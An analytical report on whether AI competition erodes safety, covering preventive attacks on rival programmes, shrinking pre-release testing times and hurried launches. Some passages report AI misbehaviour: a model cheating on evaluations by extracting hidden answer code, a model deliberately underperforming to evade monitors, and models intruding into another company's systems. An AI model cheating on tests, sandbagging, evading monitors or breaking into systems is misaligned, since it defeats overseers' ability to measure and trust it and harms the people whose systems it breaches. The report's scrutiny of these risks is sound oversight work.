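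The first three correspond to parts of the worked example. The fourth relaxes the example's assumption that a stronger rival will always take what it can, since a country has less reason to fear a friend's rise.

They apply the framework to three scenarios for how pressure to attack could turn into war, and conclude from these that war is unlikely. The pressure is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they think the change will be rapid and the first country's lead will last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

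The worked example may explain why they consider an attack to keep a monopoly on AGI more likely than one to prevent a monopoly. If a rival that caught up could take no more than the disputed benefit, a monopolist whose chance of victory will fall from 0.9 to 0.5 would fight at any cost below 8. A country whose chance will fall from 0.5 to 0.1, a shift of the same size, would fight only at a cost below 4. A monopolist would also know what AGI could do, while a country trying to stop a rival's project would have to act on a forecast.

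Burdette and Demelash rank the dangers but don't show that either is close. They reasoned about hypothetical scenarios, since no country has ever had a monopoly on AGI, and other analysts disagree about the odds. *Demonstrating Restraint* places Burdette and his colleagues at the low end of the range of opinion, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end. Those three argue that the threat of sabotage already deters states from bidding for AI dominance.

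Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in *Import AI 430* that if the risk depends on leaders' beliefs, telling politicians how powerful AI may become could help them prepare for it but could also give them a reason to attack. He also highlights one remedy from the RAND analysis, spreading AI development across many well-protected data centres so that no single strike could stop it.

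Lee's *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, an older study, suggests that military plans matter too. It compared twelve shifts in power between great powers from 1860 to 1945. War was more likely when the declining state had a manoeuvre strategy, which aims for a quick victory by outmanoeuvring the enemy, than when it planned to wear the enemy down. Twelve cases can't settle the question, but the pattern fits the worked example, where a state is more tempted to fight if it expects to lose less in the war. If the pattern holds for AI, a government that believes it has found a quick way to cripple a rival's programme would be more likely to strike than one that only expects to fall behind.

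### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest precedents for a strike on a technology that could transform a rival's power are attacks on nuclear programmes. The political scientist Jack Levy argues that even a limited shift in power can provoke an attack if it crosses an important military threshold, and he gives the nuclear threshold as the clearest example. A country with one bomb may still be much weaker than its enemy, but the enemy can no longer invade it safely.

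In a brief raid in June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Israel publicly defended the attack, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that the attack had pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret and more determined effort to build a bomb, so it may have strengthened the motive for building other facilities.

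In 2007 Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in eastern Syria but did not officially admit doing so until 2018. Its silence made it easier for Syria to avoid retaliating. A state that wants to delay a rival without starting a war therefore has good reason to keep quiet, even when outsiders can guess who was responsible.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, was more covert. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings, and for a time the damage looked like ordinary breakdowns. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. Reporters and researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has formally accepted responsibility.

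In June 2025, action against Iran's programme became open war. Israel bombed nuclear and military sites and killed nuclear scientists, and the United States then struck three nuclear facilities, including the deeply buried plant at Fordow. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. Early American estimates of the delay to Iran's programme ranged from a few months to about two years, well short of the nine periods of delay needed to make an attack worthwhile in the example above. A government that puts more weight on survival might still think a short delay is worth having.

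Iran also shows what a threatened state might accept instead of attacking. Under an agreement in 2015, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and admitted inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. This restricted what Iran could do, so other governments did not have to trust its intentions. But some of the limits were due to expire after ten or fifteen years, and the Israeli government objected that Iran would then be free to move towards a bomb, which is an example of a commitment problem. The United States left the agreement in 2018.

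Famous raids are a poor guide to how often states attack, because they exclude cases where leaders considered a strike and decided against it. In a 2010 statistical study of nuclear programmes from 1941 to 2000, political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined both attacks and serious consideration of attacks. They found both more likely when the two countries had fought before, when the country developing weapons was highly autocratic, and when the two had divergent foreign policy interests. Hostility therefore matters as well as the size of the shift, which is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's fourth variable.

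The largest shifts in power did not lead to attacks. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, and some Americans called for a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but President Truman did not start one. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but did not do so. These cases weaken any claim that a monopolist will automatically fight to stay ahead. They are also closer to an AI race between the United States and China than the raids on Iraq, Syria and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

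### What an attack on an AI programme would look like

An AI programme has many more targets than a reactor. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies and the models themselves, as well as researchers and investors. An attacker could use missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination, threats or disinformation. A saboteur might corrupt a training run so subtly that its developers blamed their own mistakes, as Iranian engineers could at first blame faulty centrifuges for damage caused by sabotage.

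Mueller points out that some of these attacks would cost very little, which gives a state reason to try them even if they are unlikely to work. This makes nuclear precedents harder to apply, because an air raid put pilots at risk and invited retaliation. A cheap cyberattack is much weaker evidence than an air raid that a government fears for its future, since it might equally be espionage or an attempt to help the attacker's own companies.

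AI also lacks an obvious equivalent of the first nuclear bomb, so a government might watch a rival's models improve for years without finding a moment when waiting became clearly more dangerous than striking. Destroying a data centre would deprive the rival of computing power but would not destroy copies of a model held elsewhere.

A state might openly attack a data centre for reasons other than fear of AI. Mueller notes that if the United States and China went to war over Taiwan, either might strike the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces. An attack would be evidence for the preventive explanation only if it came from concern about what the rival's AI would later make possible.

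The attacker's public explanation may be misleading too. According to Levy, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, for the diplomatic and domestic benefits. A government planning a preventive strike on AI would have the same reasons to wait for a provocation or to describe its action as self-defence.

### Observations that separate the two explanations

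Most conduct in the AI race falls well short of an attack, so the test has to work on milder acts too. An act's target is the easiest thing to observe, but it does not prove the motive. The evidence is stronger when a government or company accepts a real loss, such as forgone sales or the risk of retaliation, to hold a rival back.

The size of the gap is useful only if one also knows who is ahead. As a rival closes in, a leader has more reason both to cut safety and to hold that rival back. The two explanations are easier to tell apart for a country that is far behind. It has little to gain from skipping a few weeks of tests, but it may have a strong motive for sabotage if it expects the leader to gain a lasting advantage.

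Offers to negotiate can also help distinguish them, if the terms are clear. A government that fears a rival's future strength would gain little from common safety rules, but it might accept verifiable limits on that strength, as Iran's opponents did for a time.

| Observation | Corner-cutting explanation | Preventive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the act target? | The actor reduces its own safety work, such as tests, staff or safeguards. | The actor goes after a rival's chips, facilities, models or people. |
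| Does it cost the actor something? | It saves time or money at once, while others bear much of the added danger. | The actor gives up money or risks retaliation to weaken the rival. |
| Does it grow as the gap closes? | Yes. Cuts deepen when rivals are close and ease when one has a comfortable lead. | Yes for a leader that fears losing its lead. A country that is behind has more reason to act as the gap widens. |
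| Can it be traded away? | Yes, through common safety rules with checks and penalties. | Only through verified limits on the rival's power. Promises and safety rules are not enough. |

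## Has safety testing before release become shorter?

If competition leads developers to cut safety, testing is an obvious place to save time, because a week of tests before a release can delay it by a week. The best-known evidence that this has happened is a Financial Times report from April 2025. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) gives the report's main finding, that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), the newspaper's sources were eight OpenAI staff members and outside testers. They said testers had six months with GPT-4, released in March 2023, but less than a week with o3, released in April 2025. One person testing o3 called the change "a recipe for disaster".

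In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers similarly complained that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and a cap on its use meant they couldn't run large tests in the time available.

These testers are anonymous, and people who feel rushed are more likely to call a reporter than people who don't. Published records allow a partial check on what they say.

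### Published testing times

No developer or regulator publishes a consistent series of testing times. The fullest list is in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by the blogger miclchen, who quotes system cards and testers' reports up to April 2026. The blogger compiled the list with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the results. The list leaves out models for which nobody disclosed a testing time, so its entries may not be typical.

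Two other sources provide some of the missing information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for two Anthropic models. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) draws on a survey in which developers stated the longest time any outside tester had.

The table below names four testers. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, Apollo Research looks for signs that models deceive people, SecureBio specialises in biological risks, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body.

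| Release | Model | Tester | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Staff and outside testers | About six months | TechBriefly |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | miclchen |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Outside experts | About two and a half months before launch, inferred from dates | miclchen |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | OpenAI staff | About one week for tests of catastrophic risk | Washington Post, July 2024 |
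| September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | METR | About one week | miclchen |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | METR | 15 days or three weeks | miclchen |
| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | Unnamed testers | Under a week | TechBriefly |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | Outside evaluators | One week | Charnock and colleagues |
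| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Unnamed testers | Three to five weeks at most | Future of Life Institute |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | Unnamed testers | More than five weeks at most | Future of Life Institute |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | METR | Three weeks | miclchen |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
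| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | METR | Two weeks | miclchen |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |

The biggest drop in testing time comes between GPT-4 and the autumn of 2024, partly because the figures measure different things. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, so the six months cover a broad testing programme. Most later figures cover only the time one organisation had with one or two versions of a model. The two entries for GPT-4o could both be right, since outside experts were trying early versions from March, while OpenAI's own tests for catastrophic risk reportedly took a week.

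Following one tester at one developer gives a fairer comparison. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview to about three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models rose from less than a week to eight days, then fell to three working days. Neither series is long enough to show a trend, and METR's testing time rose for most of its series, whereas the Financial Times reported that testing had become shorter.

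Accounts can differ even on the length of a single test. OpenAI's system card gives 15 days for METR's work on o3, while METR reports three weeks. Other people testing o3 told the Financial Times that they had less than a week. OpenAI may have given testers access on different dates. If so, a report based on the most rushed testers would exaggerate the problem, and one based on METR would understate it.

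The published record therefore confirms that short tests are common, but not that they have kept getting shorter. The decline in testing time that testers described to Axios in July 2026 may have happened after most of these entries. METR's (2026) June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol listed the versions METR had received but not how long it had them.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations, and most of these tests were shorter. METR first received a version of GPT-5 four weeks before its release but tested it for only three. Google DeepMind and xAI reported longer tests than OpenAI did, but neither named its testers, so outsiders can't easily check their reports. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

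*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits, observes that outside testers rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch, and that the developer decides whether they get any. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains how the company pays testers and what they must keep confidential, but sets no minimum testing time. OpenAI also requires testers to get its approval before publishing their findings. METR agreed to such a review for GPT-5.6 Sol and stressed that it had not changed its conclusions as a result. It also warned the public not to treat its work as formal oversight.

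### Did they test the model that was released?

Testers often work on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through development. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI tested an early one of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Further training can add abilities or change how a model behaves, so the results may no longer apply to the released model. The trade site Outsource Accelerator quoted a former member of OpenAI's technical staff who called it "bad practice" to release a model different from the one tested.

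The versions that developers have tested before release vary, however. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave testers both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch. METR had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI reported releasing the same version of Grok 4 that had gone through its last round of safety tests.

Longer tests could make this problem worse. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change considerably over 20 business days, so testers who start early may test a model quite different from the one released. A developer could avoid this by freezing the model during testing, but that would delay the launch. Alternatively, it could let testers start early and repeat the most important tests on the final version.

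Safeguards also make testing times harder to compare. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still know a great deal about them, so testers need a version without safeguards to measure the danger. They also need a version with safeguards to measure how well those safeguards work. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that most companies reported on only one of the two. For example, Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, while Anthropic reported on versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused requests. A longer test of the wrong version could be less informative than a shorter test of both.

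### How developers defend shorter tests

OpenAI responded to the Financial Times report by citing automated tools and its testing of "near final" models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

Automation can fit more testing into fewer days, so a shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean less testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the testing of that model's safeguards as more intensive than for any earlier release. It reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on one Nvidia A100 chip to search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. That search would take a single chip about 80 years, but about 4,200 chips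 could do it in a week. OpenAI also planned to continue the search after launch.

This is good evidence that OpenAI has not simply cut its testing effort. But a search for jailbreaks starts from a known kind of failure and can try millions of variations. Discovering a danger that nobody has thought of is much harder to automate. Similarly, Charnock and colleagues say that outside testers given one to three weeks can reuse existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new methods or rerun tests that failed.

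Another defence is that developers now release models in small steps, so most of what they learned about the previous model still holds. Charnock and colleagues partly agree, since they think giving outside testers minimal access may be enough for a minor update. But version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only ten weeks after Opus 4.5, yet Apollo Research believed it needed new experiments to assess the newer model. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 as a meaningful step up in cybersecurity. The Financial Times's sources also complained that OpenAI sometimes cited an earlier model's abilities instead of testing the new one, which is safe only if the two models differ little.

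### Did shorter tests find less?

The Financial Times's sources said that testers discovered some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities only after two months. A one-week test might have missed them. But testers in 2022 were still working out what to look for, and later testers can use existing tests to check for the same capabilities on the first day.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a better-documented example of a lack of time preventing a formal external assessment. Apollo Research received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch, and another on 26 January. It expected that the experiments it needed would take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model without one from Apollo and disclosed this in the system card. Nobody knows whether Apollo would have found anything.

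Some problems show up quickly in testing. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. The cheating made it very hard to measure how long a task, in human working time, the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

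Running the same tests for more days would not have settled which figure was right, though more time to build better tests might have helped. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also conclude that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A week of testing may therefore reveal less than it did two years ago, even if no developer has cut back on testing.

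Models may also hide what they can do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when researchers pushed the model to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. This does not show that the model does so on its own. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI might try to escape human control. If so, extra weeks of testing would help with that danger only if testers used them to develop better methods.

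### Testing may also come too late

A test just before release can protect the public only from harm that starts with the release. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wrote on X that external deployment was "no longer the important barrier for harm", Axios reported. A model used inside a company for months before its release could sabotage research or misuse the company's systems during that time.

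Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests of the final version are not enough. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't examine by sending prompts to a model. And a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the incident, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

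Developers have begun to test earlier. OpenAI introduced alignment tests that models based on GPT-6 Astra had to pass before staff could use them as coding agents, followed by a period of restricted use. These tests came before internal use, so the time between a tester's first access and a public launch no longer covers all of a developer's safety testing. A developer could therefore shorten its final tests and still test more overall.

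Outsiders have also had some access that was not tied to a launch date. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess their most capable internal models over four weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, studying models during training, testing and internal use.

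Four months is far longer than anything in the table since GPT-4, but the extra time matters less if evaluators have limited access. By 4 December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models might act against users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

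A fixed waiting period would address both when safety tests happen and how long they last. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a law that would bar a company from using a substantially more capable model internally, except for safety tests, until a set number of days after registering it with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because problems that involve long tasks or many cooperating models take longer to appear.

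### Rivalry, cost or too few testers?

A shortage of testers could explain some of the pressure. METR and UK AISI appear repeatedly in the table, and each divides its staff among several developers. But a shortage affects how much work testers can do in a week more than how many weeks they get, because the developer decides when to hand over a model and when to launch it. Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

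Cost explains the quality of tests better than it explains their length. The head of a testing company told Axios that to build a realistic cybersecurity test, the company would need to buy details of unknown software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. That price is high for a small evaluator but not for OpenAI, which was worth $300 billion in April 2025. Computing power is scarcer than money, and a developer that lends more of it to testers has less for its customers and its own research. This could explain the shared connections and usage caps, but neither the price of tests nor the shortage of computing power would force a developer to wait until a week before launch to hand over a model.

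The main drawback of longer testing may be the delay. Even a developer without competitors would lose revenue by waiting, so haste alone doesn't prove that competition is the cause. Competition adds the fear of losing customers to a rival. The Financial Times's sources blamed this fear, and mentioned the progress of DeepSeek and other makers of freely downloadable models. The sources were close to the decisions, but their view of the motive is only testimony, and OpenAI disputed their account of its testing.

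The testing times do little to support the corner-cutting explanation. Competition was intensifying between September 2024 and August 2025, yet METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days to three weeks. If that explanation were right, developers would also cut back most on tests for rare disasters. City AM reports that some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons, but the GPT-5.6 system card describes safeguards and tests aimed specifically at biological and cyber misuse.

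Rivalry can even improve outside evaluators' access. According to Mowshowitz, Altman made his promise about them in response to a similar one from Anthropic. The promise was easy to make, and OpenAI has so far kept only part of it, but a developer that competes on its reputation for safety may have a reason to match a rival's precautions as well as its speed.

Rules that bind every developer would better test the corner-cutting explanation, because a developer could then allow more time for testing without falling behind competitors. The European code has had a standard of 20 business days since July 2025, but the documented tests of later Anthropic and OpenAI models were still much shorter. The code allows exceptions, though, so it is not a uniform minimum. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois law will require independent audits of the largest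 developers from 2028. Those audits will check whether developers comply with the law, but they won't guarantee testers a set number of weeks.

The evidence is fairly strong that developers let launch dates limit outside testing, and moderate that testing before release has become shorter since GPT-4. It is weak evidence that competition is the reason. Comparing the launch dates with what competitors were doing at the time provides better evidence of that.

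## Do rivals' releases make developers ship sooner?

A company may have chosen its launch date months earlier, so launching a few days after a rival doesn't show that it was responding. A planned date that changed after the rival's launch is better evidence. Companies rarely publish their planned dates, so most of the evidence comes from leaks and executives' remarks.

Building a leading model takes many months, so a company that wants to answer a rival within weeks has to release something it already has. It can then save time mainly by shortening final tests, safety reports and launch preparations.

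### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google had a language model called LaMDA but no public chatbot. Three weeks later, ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* repeated a New York Times report that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected several groups, with teams from research, trust and safety, and other departments reassigned to help develop and release AI products. According to Deccan Herald, Pichai declared a "code red", and company slides listed plans for more than 20 new products in 2023.

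Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release. According to Search Engine Land, Microsoft planned to unveil a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot the next day. In Google's demonstration, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. HotHardware's *Google Employees Slam CEO For Rushed Dumpster Fire Reveal Of ChatGPT Rival* describes the staff anger that followed. The Washington Post's *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* also reports unease over Google's decision to release Bard and lower its standards for launches.

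This is the clearest case of a rival's launch changing a developer's plans, and the reassignment of trust and safety teams suggests that Google gained some of the speed by cutting back on safety work. However, the visible damage came from an everyday mistake and fell on Google itself, which lost nearly $100 billion in market value in a day. The case provides little evidence about how Google treated rarer and more serious dangers.

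Microsoft's chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, so some members of the public were using the model five weeks before OpenAI officially released it on 14 March. Within days, users had drawn threats and declarations of love from the chatbot, and Microsoft limited conversations to five questions at a time. Microsoft had seen a chance to win users from Google, a much larger competitor whose search engine had no chatbot. At the launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "the race starts today". A company may therefore hurry because it is briefly ahead, even when no rival has released a product it needs to match.

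### DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's promise

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost less than its American competitors and performed about as well. Sam Altman responded on 27 January by promising "much better models", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). In the same post he wrote, "We will pull up some releases" (BGR, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*).

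Chief executives seldom admit so openly that a competitor has changed their schedule. But Altman didn't name a model, and Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* also quotes him as saying that OpenAI was mostly excited to continue with its research roadmap. OpenAI released a small model, o3-mini, later that week, but Altman had announced before R1 came out that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away.

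One later change did bring a release forward. Altman had planned to include o4-mini, another small model, in GPT-5, but OpenAI released it with o3 on 16 April, almost four months before GPT-5. No public document connects that decision to DeepSeek, so while the episode is good evidence that OpenAI wanted to respond to DeepSeek, it is weak evidence that OpenAI did so.

### Gemini 3 and the second "code red"

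The release of GPT-5.2 is easier to trace:

- **18 November 2025:** Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which topped several rankings of AI models.
- **1 December:** Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. According to Fortune (2025), the memo promised that a new model would arrive the following week and that it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests.
- **5 December:** The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved GPT-5.2 from later in December to 9 December, as TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* recounts.
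- **11 December:** OpenAI released GPT-5.2, 29 days after GPT-5.1.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). The company had worked on the model for many months, and some business customers had been trying it for several weeks.

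Simo's account and the leak can both be true, because OpenAI could have moved up the launch of a model that was almost ready. If the original date was in December, the launch came at most 20 days early. OpenAI did not disclose what it shortened, which could have been testing, marketing or a margin left for delays. Simo said OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols.

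During the code red, Altman also postponed several other OpenAI projects to put more staff and computing power into ChatGPT. Counting only the launches that a rival speeds up would therefore exaggerate the overall effect.

### How much faster are releases now?

The table below counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models with a new version number. It leaves out OpenAI's "mini" models and later variants of a version already on sale. Release months for recent models come mainly from Free Systems' *Model Cards* and Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. The average gap is the number of days in the period divided by the number of releases.

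| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (Mar) | Claude 1 (Mar), 2 (Jul), 2.1 (Nov) | Gemini 1.0 (Dec) | 365 ÷ 5 = 73 days |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May), o1 (Sep) | Claude 3 (Mar), 3.5 (Jun) | Gemini 1.5 (Feb), 2.0 (Dec) | 366 ÷ 6 = 61 days |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (Feb), GPT-4.1 (Apr), o3 (Apr), GPT-5 (Aug), GPT-5.1 (Nov), GPT-5.2 (Dec) | Claude 3.7 (Feb), 4 (May), 4.1 (Aug), 4.5 (Sep) | Gemini 2.5 (Mar), 3 (Nov) | 365 ÷ 12 = 30 days |
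| 2026, to 22 September | GPT-5.3 (Feb), GPT-5.4 (Mar), GPT-5.5 (Apr), GPT-5.6 (Jul), GPT-6 (Sep) | Claude 4.6 (Feb), 4.7 (Apr), 4.8 (May), 5 (Jun), 5.1 (Sep), 5.5 (Sep) | Gemini 3.1 (Feb), 3.5 (May), 3.6 (Jul), 3.7 (Aug), 3.8 (Sep) | 265 ÷ 16 = 17 days |

A Chinese article, 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), finds a similar change using a different definition of a major model. By its count, the average gap between major models from OpenAI and Anthropic combined fell from 73 days in 2023 to 18 in 2026. It also counts at least 28 major models from ten Chinese developers between January and 22 September 2026.

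The three companies did not speed up together. OpenAI's average gap between releases fell from 183 days in 2024 to 61 in 2025, then only slightly, to 53, in 2026. Google's stayed at 183 days in 2025 and fell to 53 in 2026. Four of Google's five releases in the 2026 row were Flash models, its faster and cheaper line. Its next top model after Gemini 3.1 Pro was Gemini 4 Argon, which came out about 236 days later, in October.

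### Crowded weeks in 2026

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic updated its two most capable models on Tuesday, Meta and Google released new models on Wednesday, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. 21世纪经济报道's *GPT-6、Gemini、Muse密集迭代，大模型王座不再稳固* (2026) reports that a rival overtook one new model within five hours. Five hours is too short to build a model, so the rival could at most have moved the launch of one it had already finished.

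IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report, quotes Altman saying that all the companies were picking up the pace. He attributed the number of releases that week partly to everyone returning from their summer holidays. Chinese developers also share a holiday calendar, and four of them released major models in the week before the Spring Festival.

Some launches will also coincide by chance. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, 5 February. If the 16 releases in the table's last row had fallen on random days, the chance that two of the companies shared at least one launch date would have been about 27%. The real chance is higher because companies avoid weekends. OpenAI and Anthropic launched models on the same day again on 22 September, which makes coincidence less likely. But shared dates don't show which company changed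 its launch date or whether either skipped safety work.

### Other reasons for the speed-up

AI now does much of the work of building AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* quotes Anthropic as saying it merged about 2,500 code changes per day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 per day in September. According to 新智元, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude could lead on its own rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This may help explain the pace of releases in 2026, but OpenAI's releases had already become three times as frequent in 2025.

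Smaller steps between releases better explain part of the change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 that is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, released the month before. A company that divides the same progress among more launches will appear to speed up even if its research does not. Rivalry might still be the reason companies do this. Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor quoted by IT之家, said developers want to keep reminding customers that they are innovating at least as fast as their competitors.

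Cheaper training could have a similar effect, since improving an existing model usually costs less than training a new one from scratch. Developers disclose too little about their methods for anyone to test this. For example, OpenAI vice president Aidan Clark told reporters that the company had made improvements across the board for GPT-5.2, but declined to give details.

Developers also need money, and would even without rivals, though competition makes the need more urgent. In December 2025, Fortune reported that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion and needed more subscription revenue to satisfy investors. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both moving towards a stock-market listing, and private investors valued each at close to $1 trillion.

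Many causes changed at once, so the averages can't show how much of the speed-up came from rivals. Individual cases are more informative, and those from 2023 and 2025 are fairly good evidence that a rival's launch led a company to change its plans. GPT-5.2 probably shipped days or weeks earlier as a result. The dates alone can't show whether a company would have done more safety work under its original plan.

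### Releases without safety reports

A missing safety report is closer to direct evidence of a cut, because the company has launched before completing work that it would normally publish. The best-documented delays are these:

| Model | Release | Matching safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 6 weeks |
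| Gemini 3 Deep Think (updated) | 12 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 1 week |

Google had promised the American government and an international summit that it would publish such reports, and Fortune (2025) described the lack of one for Gemini 2.5 Pro as an apparent breach of that promise. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared three weeks later and promised a fuller technical report once the model family became generally available. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that the six-page card was "meager". In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. The company told Fortune (2025) that it had kept its commitments and that UK AISI and other outsiders had tested the model. If so, Google had the model tested but was late to publish the results, which is less serious than skipping the tests.

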